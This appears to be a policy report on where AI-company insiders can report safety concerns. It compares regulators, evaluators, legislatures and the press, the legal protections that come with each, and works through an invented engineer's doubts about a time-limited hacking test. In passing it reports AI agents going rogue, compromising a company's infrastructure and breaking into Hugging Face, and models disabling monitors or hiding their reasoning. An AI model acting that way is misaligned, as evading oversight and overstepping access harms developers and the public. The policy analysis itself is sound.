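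Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of the law. They will also test whether the office's staff can run a technical investigation. For example, the Commission could demand access to the deactivated prototype, which METR could not run, but someone would have to decide whether it was worth restoring and what to test it for.

The cases provide much less evidence about the whistleblower tool. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and nobody has said that a report from staff prompted the Commission's questions. An insider could still help by telling the office what to ask for. For example, an official who knew about the two OpenAI employees' reported warnings about monitoring could request them by date and recipient, instead of asking for "documents relating to safety", a request that might produce thousands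 of pages without them.

### California's two offices

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 and divides the work between the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General receives reports from employees and enforces the law in court. In November 2025, AIWI expected the Attorney General's office to introduce a whistleblower channel for these reports.

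The law covers an employee's report that a company has broken the law's rules, or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". Ganz and Koch summarise this as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also arise in one of the ways the law lists, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Ganz and Koch would leave the list open because nobody can foresee every way a new technology might cause a disaster.

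For many technical concerns, the engineer's easiest argument would be that the company said something untrue. Senate Bill 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promised a thorough hacking test and ran a cursory one, the Attorney General's lawyers could compare the promise with the test log, but they would need a specialist to tell them whether the test was cursory.

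Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, is far higher for a large company. Ganz and Koch note that annual revenue in the industry is often above $5 billion, and at that level the EU's maximum would be $150 million.

Under Senate Bill 53, the Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires, receives reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

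The office must review reports from developers, but it is only permitted, not required, to review those from the public. An engineer who used the public form would have no guarantee that anyone would read the report. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

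The largest developers must regularly send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could make an engineer's report much more useful. If an engineer reported that an internal model had disabled a monitor, an official could check whether the company's latest summary included the incident. The office can't penalize a company for an omission, but it can pass reports to other state agencies.

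It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The centre's staff could probably understand a report about stolen passwords, but they may find it harder to judge one about a model that hides its reasoning. Senate Bill 53 doesn't require either office to employ AI specialists.

The law also sets no deadline for replying to an employee. It is stricter with companies, which must send monthly updates to staff who use their internal channels. Starting in January 2027, both state offices must publish annual reports with anonymised information about what they have received. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the offices get or what they do with them.

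The Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about four months after it happened, which shows that the state can bring a large case. But by then METR had published a detailed account of what the agents did, and OpenAI had admitted the breach. The lawsuit doesn't show how the same lawyers would handle an anonymous report about an experiment that no outsider had examined.

### New York

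Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and after amendments agreed with the legislature, it will take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

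The law also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That department is used to demanding records from powerful companies and checking their claims. It will have to learn to recognize an unsafe model, and we can't predict from its record with banks how quickly it will learn.

Nobody can judge the new office's speed or results before it opens. The RAISE Act doesn't set up a special channel for employees. An engineer in New York can already write to the Attorney General under the state's general whistleblower law, but the Attorney General's office wasn't designed to assess AI.

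### Members of Congress

Congress has no common form for reports. An engineer can write to any member or committee, and the first reader will usually be a staffer, who may have worked on AI policy for years or may cover it alongside farming and veterans' affairs. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, now has a technology team, but lawmakers also rely heavily on outside experts.

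Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing in September 2026 with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and with Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators. Senators could learn a lot from Cotra in an afternoon, but the knowledge would be general, and they would still need someone to read the next report from an engineer.

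Sanders announced the briefing after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing pre-training research there and at OpenAI. His resignation letter on X got more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said lawmakers should "act with urgency".

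Coxon had reached Congress by speaking publicly, but he doesn't appear to have testified there. He was scheduled to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, alongside Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former AI company employees to come forward publicly or in confidence.

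The hearing shows how a legislature can use an insider. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), former AI researchers warned that humanity might lose control of AI, and the companies' representatives couldn't quantify the worst-case risk. The exchange put that serious gap on the public record, but it couldn't establish whether a particular model was dangerous. Anthropic planned to send the head of its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff.

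In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that several groups of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised the company's internal infrastructure. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of these incidents, for six days. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

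Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he was mainly explaining what others had discovered. His explanation was still valuable, because a subcommittee that understands the limits of METR's inquiry can ask for what the inquiry left out. He also argued that the government should make companies use less of their computing power to automate AI research. Any regulator would need a new law to act on that idea, and Congress could pass one.

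A congressional committee can issue subpoenas for documents and witnesses, but individual members generally can't. The 20 House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about its dismissals, for example, were in the minority and could set a deadline for answers but not enforce it. The Senate was investigating OpenAI by September, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Congress can't use an investigation to fine a company or order it to repair a model.

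Congress has no general deadline for answering people who report AI concerns, and its offices don't publish how many they help. An engineer should ask a member's office who will read the report and whether a technical adviser can see it, preferably before sending details.

### How the offices compare with AIWI's standard

In a July 2026 guide to AI whistleblowing law for AIWI, Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving reports have technical AI expertise or "ready access" to it. The agencies should also keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, allow anonymous reports, and regularly publish how many cases they receive, how these end and how long they take. Ganz and Koch also call for deadlines, citing the EU's whistleblower directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

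| Recipient | Technical expertise | Deadline to acknowledge and reply | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Technology specialists and a panel of 60 experts | Seven working days; three months, or six in exceptional cases | Evaluate a model, take it off the market or fine the company |
| California Attorney General | Not required by Senate Bill 53 | None under Senate Bill 53 | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
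| California Office of Emergency Services | A cybersecurity centre; AI specialists not required | None under Senate Bill 53 | Pass reports to other agencies |
| New York | New AI office not yet in operation | RAISE Act not yet in force | From 2027, sue for up to $3 million per repeat violation |
| Congress | Varies by office; often outside experts | None | Subpoena by a committee; new laws |

The AI Office comes closest to meeting the standard because it modelled its reporting channel on the same directive, and both Ganz and AIWI advised on the channel. AIWI disclosed its role and said the office still had to prove in practice that it could enforce the rules.

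The deadlines matter because, as Ganz and Koch say, people who expect no action are less likely to report. An engineer who hears nothing for six weeks may assume that no one is acting on the report. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before Senate Bill 53 became law, reports preliminary survey results in which very few insiders at AI companies trusted the government to handle reports quickly and knowledgeably. One insider said they wouldn't currently try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency.

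But three months is too long to wait when a launch is days away. A receiving office should have a technical reader look at urgent reports within a day or two, even if the full investigation takes much longer.

The requirement for "ready access" to expertise is also loose, because an office could meet it by having an expert available without ever consulting one. The SEC's investigators in the Madoff case had ready access to an options expert and ignored his advice. A safer rule would require a technical expert to read every report before the office closes it.

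Some of the regulators' weaknesses come with their power. If a regulator could fine a company for anything an expert found worrying, companies couldn't know what the law required of them. The law therefore has to define what a regulator can act on, and those definitions will always leave out some real dangers. A company facing a large fine also needs time to see the evidence and answer it, which makes regulators slower than METR.

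A shortage of specialists is different, because a regulator can hire or borrow them without weakening anyone's rights. California could sign a contract similar to the European AI Office's contract with METR before a difficult report arrives. It would have to choose carefully, because there are so few evaluators that the one it hired might already have people working inside the company it was investigating.

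## How does legal protection depend on the recipient?

If an engineer in San Francisco discovers that their company has broken its published safety framework, California law forbids the company to fire them for telling the state's Attorney General. But no California whistleblower statute prevents the company from firing them for sending the same account to METR.

The company could also sue the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. Separate laws govern dismissals and these lawsuits, so an engineer may be protected from one but not the other.

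No federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. They rely on state laws, federal laws for particular industries such as railways and food, and court rulings against dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. An engineer fired for talking to METR might make a public-policy argument, but even a lawyer would struggle to predict the result.

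### California

The California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator is none of these, even one who works in the same building.

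The section also applies if a company punishes someone because it believes they may report to the government. An engineer dismissed after talking to METR could argue that the company believed they might report to the Attorney General next, but would need evidence of that belief.

Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who reports that a hacking test lasted only an hour should therefore leave out the training method that made the model good at hacking.

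The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protection for reports of some dangers that break no law. This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Private evaluators aren't on this list either, nor is the state's Office of Emergency Services. Other employees can still report violations of Senate Bill 53 to any government agency under section 1102.5.

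A covered employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

### New York and Congress

New York Labor Law section 740 protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or anything they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A danger to only one person can qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, whereas Senate Bill 53 covers only catastrophic dangers.

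To be legally protected, a report must go to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes members of Congress and federal, state and local agencies. An engineer generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. They can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy the evidence.

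Congress had considered but not passed a national law by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version of the defence bill that month, and the House passed its own in July. The committee's leaders released the negotiated text of the bill on December 8 but did not mention the whistleblower protections in their announcement.

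Grassley's bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. It would cover reports of violations of federal law and of substantial and specific dangers from AI. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most of the standards for a strong AI whistleblower law. But the bill wouldn't protect reports to private evaluators.

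Congress could also weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. California's Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether the state's covered employees keep their extra protection could depend on the final wording of any such bill.

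### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

The federal trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), covers confidential disclosures made to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The statute doesn't mention private evaluators. It does allow disclosure to an official "indirectly", so an engineer who reported to an evaluator could argue that the evaluator was only passing the report on to an official. That argument looks untested, and it would fail if the evaluator never forwarded the report.

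The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Suppose an engineer in New York tells the state's Attorney General about a dangerous but legal model and reveals a secret training method in the report. Section 740 forbids the company from firing the engineer for reporting the danger, but the company might still sue over the secret.

The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law and doesn't mention breach of contract. According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but people may still stay silent for fear of an agreement that a court wouldn't enforce. Senate Bill 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. Under Grassley's bill, no contract could waive a whistleblower's rights.

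A company can always permit a disclosure. An engineer who tells an embedded evaluator only what the company has authorised doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement, so the scope of that permission may matter more than any statute.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and people who work under a company's contractors or suppliers. They can report directly to a public authority, including the European AI Office, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. They also aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

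The directive treats an act that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if the act is technically lawful. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But it doesn't cover a confidential message to a private evaluator, which is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so an engineer could have more protection for going public than for consulting an outside expert privately.

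An engineer in San Francisco has little legal protection when reporting to the European AI Office. The EU Whistleblower Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, and the US trade-secret immunity provision doesn't mention foreign officials. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers anonymity, which makes retaliation less likely but gives the engineer no remedy if the company identifies them.

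British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be illegal. Workers can most easily claim protection for telling their employer or a legal adviser. They can also go to the "prescribed persons" the government lists for particular subjects. The list includes members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, which covers risks to the public from people's work. An engineer might argue that this includes the risks from a dangerous model, but the agency wasn't set up to test AI.

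AISI doesn't appear to be on the list. A worker who tells AISI or METR must satisfy stricter conditions. They must believe the allegation is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain, and they must usually have told their employer first or have a good reason for not doing so. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances, which include who receives it, so a confidential report to an expert evaluator should be easier to defend than a call to a newspaper. If the disclosure qualifies, the employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it.

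The table summarises how these laws treat each recipient.

| Recipient | Protection from dismissal | Protection from a claim for breach of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | UK; the California and New York statutes don't name private lawyers | US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations; UK |
| Private or embedded evaluator | UK only, on strict conditions | Whatever the company has authorised; UK on strict conditions |
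| US centre (CAISSI) | California for violations, and probably for catastrophic dangers reported by covered employees; New York for violations and specific dangers | US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK only, on strict conditions | UK on strict conditions; no US immunity |
| EU AI Office | People covered by EU countries' whistleblower laws | The same people; no US immunity |
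| California Attorney General | California for violations, and for catastrophic dangers reported by covered employees | US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations; ban on contracts that block covered employees' reports |
| California Office of Emergency Services | California for violations | US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations |
| New York Attorney General | New York for violations and specific dangers | US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations |
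| Member of Congress | New York; uncertain in California | Probably US trade-secret immunity for suspected violations |
| Journalist | None under the US statutes above; EU and UK in limited cases | The same limited cases in the EU and UK |

### Dangers that break no law

Reporting to the right recipient may not protect an engineer if the law doesn't cover the danger. Senate Bill 53 covers a model that launches a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight but not one that follows a human's instructions to attack, however large the damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also doesn't cover deaths that would occur in separate incidents. An engineer may have no way to tell whether a new kind of failure would kill 40 people, which is below the law's threshold, or 60, which is above it.

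The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports. Grassley's bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from a law for federal employees, and Gitau and colleagues cite three decades of court decisions on what it means. But the bill protects a report only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove this condition because a company could use almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

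Bullock and Arnold expect that Grassley's bill wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. It might therefore not cover an engineer who suspects that a model hides its reasoning but can't yet describe how the model would hurt anyone.

Employees also have more violations to report when their company makes more precise promises. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a response to a draft California policy report, warned that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. Senate Bill 53 has a milder form of this problem, since it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague safety framework.

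### Which staff the law covers

Senate Bill 53 leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the term to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people responsible for catastrophic risks. An engineer who finds a fault in a model's scoring code might have to wait for a lawsuit to learn which reading applies.

Oakland Privacy supported an early draft of California's AI safety law, but the group's Tracy Rosenberg complained that the final text was "winnowed down" to certain staff and certain threats, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's laws also leave out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack and test their models, though a long-term contractor might persuade a court that they were an employee.

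Covered employees may still doubt that the law would make up for what they could lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, including roughly $245,000 to $317,000 (44–57%) in equity. Courts disagree about when a dismissed worker can recover unvested equity. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, less than a week's pay at that median. A dismissed worker on a visa might also have to leave the country.

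Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include equity in compensation, protect visa holders and allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. They also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California already does.

### Concerns raised as part of the job

Reporting problems is part of a safety researcher's job, so a company can argue that a researcher who criticised a test was doing ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 rule out this argument by protecting reports whether or not they are part of someone's job. Senate Bill 53's own whistleblower rules have no such wording, although they cover only employees whose job is to deal with these risks. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI laws explicitly protect reports made as part of someone's job.

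The three researchers in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals maintain that their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs, according to a statement quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Even if that is true, a rule protecting concerns raised at work would not have settled the dispute, because such a rule helps only when the recipient also qualifies, and METR doesn't qualify under California's statutes.

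### Evaluators' own employees

An employee of an outside evaluator may notice that an AI company has misreported a test to a regulator. The evaluator has little reason to punish the employee, but the AI company could cut off the evaluator's access or ask it to take the employee off the project. Grassley's bill probably wouldn't help, since it covers a company's employees and contractors but not the staff of an outside organisation that tests its models.

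Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would also bind any company that can influence that person's work through a contract. Congress closed a similar gap in 2010, when it extended the whistleblower protections in a corporate fraud law to employees of subsidiaries. By then, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. The Supreme Court later ruled that the law also protected contractors' employees.

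These amendments would protect an evaluator's employee who goes to the government, but not an engineer who goes to an evaluator. Gitau and colleagues' proposal would also protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who helped write it, published a guide the same month that recommended against such a rule because it has no precedent in the United States.

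### How patient safety organisations work

American law has a precedent for protecting confidential reports to private experts. In 2005, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act created patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of medical errors and near misses. Many are private companies or nonprofits. A federal health agency lists the organisations that meet the law's conditions.

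Suppose a nurse sees a colleague almost give a patient the wrong drug because two vials look alike. The nurse can report this directly to a patient safety organisation, or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. The hospital can't fire or demote the nurse for reporting in good faith. If it does, the nurse can sue for reinstatement and back pay. The organisation can look for similar reports from other hospitals and recommend different labels.

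A federal privilege protects the report and the organisation's analysis. A patient's lawyer can't obtain them or use them in court, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime. Anyone who improperly discloses them risks a fine. The privilege doesn't cover medical records or other original documents. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

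To qualify, an organisation must have patient safety as its main purpose, employ suitable experts, work with more than one healthcare provider and disclose its other financial ties to those providers. Health insurers can't qualify, and neither can bodies that license or regulate providers.

A legislature could adapt this model for AI. A public agency would approve evaluators, and companies could not fire or sue an engineer for confidentially reporting a danger to an approved evaluator if the engineer reasonably believed the danger was real. The evaluator would have to keep the engineer's name secret. Courts and regulators could still obtain the company's test logs and training records, just as they can obtain a patient's medical record.

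The medical privilege keeps the analysis out of lawsuits, which encourages hospitals to cooperate. Copying the privilege in full could help an AI company hide a serious finding. An AI law should therefore let the evaluator tell a regulator about any danger it has verified, without naming the engineer.

### The case against protecting reports to evaluators

Such a law would spread secrets to more people. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Limiting protection to approved evaluators would prevent the most obvious abuses, but hackers have already targeted METR, and an evaluator's employee might later take a job with a competitor.

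Approving evaluators would also be hard to do well. An agency would have to examine each evaluator's security, finances, personal ties and technical skill, and repeat the check as staff changed. The agency would need much of the expertise that regulators currently lack. Officials might withdraw approval from an evaluator that had embarrassed the government or a company it favoured.

To avoid conflicts of interest, a sensible rule would stop evaluators from receiving reports about companies they work with. But every evaluator with the right skills might have an agreement with an engineer's employer, which would leave the engineer with nobody to approach.

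Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office instead. Companies would know where their secrets were going, and the office could hire evaluators when it needed them. This would be simpler than approving private recipients, and US trade-secret immunity already covers disclosures to officials about suspected violations. But a government office wouldn't help an engineer who distrusts the government, and protecting reports of dangers that break no law would still require a new law.

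A legislature could start by protecting reports to approved evaluators only when the reports contain no trade secrets. An engineer could then safely tell an evaluator that a team had stopped a test after an hour, but would have to take the details of a secret training method to a lawyer or an official. Engineers would sometimes misjudge what counts as a trade secret, so the law should protect honest mistakes. If the evaluators kept the first reports confidential, the law could later protect reports that contain trade secrets too.

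## Which recipient suits which concern, and in what order?

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco states in a published safety report that its new model is below the company's danger threshold for hacking. The company had promised to treat a model as dangerous if it could break into at least 10 of 20 practice networks without human help. The company reports that the new model broke into three. A few customers already have the model, and the company plans to release it to everyone in six weeks.

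Dana, an invented engineer who helped run the test, doubts the result. Her team gave the model one attempt at each network and stopped it after an hour. It failed 17 times, but in nine of those cases it was still making progress when time ran out, and in four it refused to try. Only the other four look like real failures. With more time and no refusals, it might have broken into as many as 16 networks, so the test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on.

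More testing can change such a judgement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first thought that its Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. After more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Dana raises the problem with her manager, who replies that an hour is the team's usual limit.

### A confidential adviser

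Dana could ask an anonymous advice service when a one-hour test is long enough to show that a model is below a threshold. An expert might tell her to check how many attempts were still making progress at the cutoff and whether anyone has run a longer test.

The expert might also suggest finding out why the company chose an hour. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations and argue that regulation should make developers state and justify such assumptions. If the company had found that extra time made no difference to a very similar model, Dana might have less to worry about.

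Dana can tell a lawyer the exact numbers, and the lawyer might notice that the published statement could break California's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which would give Dana a legally protected way to report it. But neither the lawyer nor the expert can see the logs or make the company repeat the test.

A lawyer might answer within days, but written opinions from experts could take three of Dana's six weeks. Dana is most likely to leak information through the question itself, if it mentions 20 networks and a one-hour limit.

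### An embedded evaluator

An evaluator already working inside the company could settle the technical question fastest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists test transcripts and elicitation logs among the records a company could share with embedded evaluators. An evaluator with those records could read the 17 failures in a day or two, then repeat the 13 doubtful attempts, allowing ten hours for each and using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The repeated attempts could finish overnight if they ran in parallel.

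The company might then act quickly. When METR found a bug that left some of the AI agents at Anthropic unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues.

But the evaluator may be working on something else. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, but those tests look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, not hacking ability, so the review may not cover a concern like Dana's. Publication can also take much longer than the check. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

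The main weakness of going to an evaluator is source protection. Under evaluators' current terms, Dana's company might learn that she had spoken to one. If her job already allows her to discuss this test, she can tell the evaluator which logs to read. Otherwise, she should talk to her lawyer first.

### A national institute

The UK's AI Security Institute could repeat the test with longer attempts, perhaps within a few weeks if it already has the model. If the model then broke into 12 networks, the institute would know, without seeing any of Dana's documents, that the published conclusion was wrong.

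It still wouldn't know whether the company had realised this, because it can't demand the original logs. It also couldn't delay the release. Asking why the company had stopped after exactly an hour might reveal that someone on the team had talked.

### A regulator

A regulator could find out both what the model can do and what the company knew. Suppose a manager received an email saying that nine attempts were unfinished, but approved the safety report anyway. The email would be evidence that the company had made a misleading statement as well as run a poor test.

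California's Attorney General could sue over that statement, and the EU AI Office could restrict the model's sale in Europe. But the AI Office can take three months or more to give feedback, and Dana's company could release the model long before then.

The regulator's requests could still give her away. Demanding the logs of the nine unfinished attempts would show that the regulator had inside help, so it should instead ask for the logs of all the company's hacking tests from the past year.

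### The press

A journalist could ask outside experts about the test, look for a second source, and publish within days or weeks. Publicity sometimes gets a company to act. For example, OpenAI published rules for disclosing its models' misbehaviour soon after outsiders exposed its agents' posts on the German wiki.

But a journalist can't inspect the company's logs, and Dana can't control what the journalist prints. Criminals could learn from a detailed story that the model is better at hacking than the company admits. The company would probably look for the source among the people who ran the test, and the main American whistleblower statutes wouldn't protect Dana.

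### The recipients compared

The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are rough judgements about Dana's case, and some would change for a different concern.

| | Confidential adviser | Embedded evaluator | National institute | Regulator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4: experts chosen to fit the question | 5: tests models for a living | 5: has its own hacking specialists | 3: the EU office has specialists; California may need to hire them | 2: has to find experts and judge between them |
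| Access | 1: sees no company records | 4: can read the logs if its assignment covers the test | 3: can test the model but can't demand logs | 4: can demand logs but must know what to ask for | 1: sees only what sources provide |
| Power to compel | 1: none | 2: can go to the board or publish | 2: can warn ministers | 5: can sue, fine or restrict sales | 2: can only apply public pressure |
| Independence | 4: no ties to the company, but the field is small | 2: the company can end the arrangement | 3: the company doesn't pay it but controls some of its access | 4: has its own legal authority but may face political pressure | 4: owes the company nothing but wants a story |
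| Source protection | 5: legal privilege, or anonymous questions | 1: no announced promise of confidentiality | 2: no advertised channel for staff | 4: can take anonymous reports, but its questions may give clues | 2: may hide her name, but the story gives clues |
| Speed | 3: days for a lawyer, weeks for experts | 5: a day or two to check | 3: weeks, if it already has the model | 2: usually months | 4: days or weeks |

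The regulator has the highest total, 22 out of 30, but adding up the scores is misleading. The regulator's power does little for Dana if the regulator acts after the release, as does the evaluator's speed if she could lose her job for talking to one.

### What order makes sense

Dana should see a lawyer and send the anonymous question in the first week. If her job allows her to discuss the test with an embedded evaluator, she should do that next. If it doesn't, or if the company ignores the evaluator, she should report to the Attorney General through her lawyer. The lawyer could also ask a national institute, without naming Dana or the company, whether it would look at a test of this kind. She should go to the press last, after getting legal advice, and only if the danger is serious and the authorities have failed to act.

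The order is different for other concerns. A researcher who suspects that a model hides its reasoning may have no violation to report, and so should contact technical recipients before a regulator. An engineer who can prove that the company skipped a promised test doesn't need an expert to interpret the evidence, and can go to a regulator as soon as a lawyer has checked the report.

An engineer who finds weak security does best to report it inside the company first, because every outsider who hears about it could leak it. If managers ignore the warning, the engineer's lawyer can approach a government body that handles such information securely. When harm is imminent, an engineer should contact a lawyer and a regulator on the same day rather than wait weeks for expert opinions.

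### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

Dana has to work all this out herself because nobody designed these recipients as a single system. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to design one in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind.

Under one proposal, developers would report safety information to the government, and independent experts would advise both. The government would receive everything, including details of how companies train their models. The experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, as would other developers that contributed information of their own.

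Kolt and colleagues thought a government recipient needed secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They suggested sending different information to different bodies, such as cybersecurity reports to a cybersecurity agency. The experts would need specialist knowledge that the government lacked and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

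The proposal gave workers no reporting role of their own. Dana's company would have reported that its model broke into three networks out of 20, and the experts might not have thought to ask about the time limit. Kolt and colleagues recognised that companies might misreport, deliberately or by accident, and suggested penalties and independent auditors. An insider's report would have been another safeguard.

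Governments have since built parts of this system. California now collects confidential risk summaries from the largest developers, but President Trump revoked the federal order that Kolt and colleagues cited as an early reporting requirement. The European Union has done the most to involve outside experts. In June 2026, it appointed 60 of them to a scientific panel for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

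### Design one: a single office that refers reports onward

Beri and Baker recommend a central whistleblower office for the whole AI industry, with an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. Their office would also investigate. A smaller version could leave investigations to others and work like this:

1. Dana reports anonymously through a website or a lawyer.
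2. A technical specialist and a lawyer both read the report within two working days.
3. The office tells Dana what else it needs to know and whether her concern seems well founded.
4. It removes her name and other clues, then sends the technical question to a national institute and the possible false statement to the Attorney General.
5. It sets each of them a deadline, tells Dana what they decide, and tries another recipient if nobody acts.

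This would mean engineers don't need to know which agency handles what. It would also let one body see complaints from across the industry, so it might notice when several companies' engineers report similar problems.

However, the office would have no power of its own, and more people would see a report each time it was referred. The office would be a waste of time if the bodies receiving its reports lacked the staff to investigate them.

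Beri and Baker also want to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does, at 10–30% or more. At 10–30%, Dana would receive $100,000–$300,000 from California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, which may be less than a year's pay. They point out that the award should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and its employee could break the law together and split the profit.

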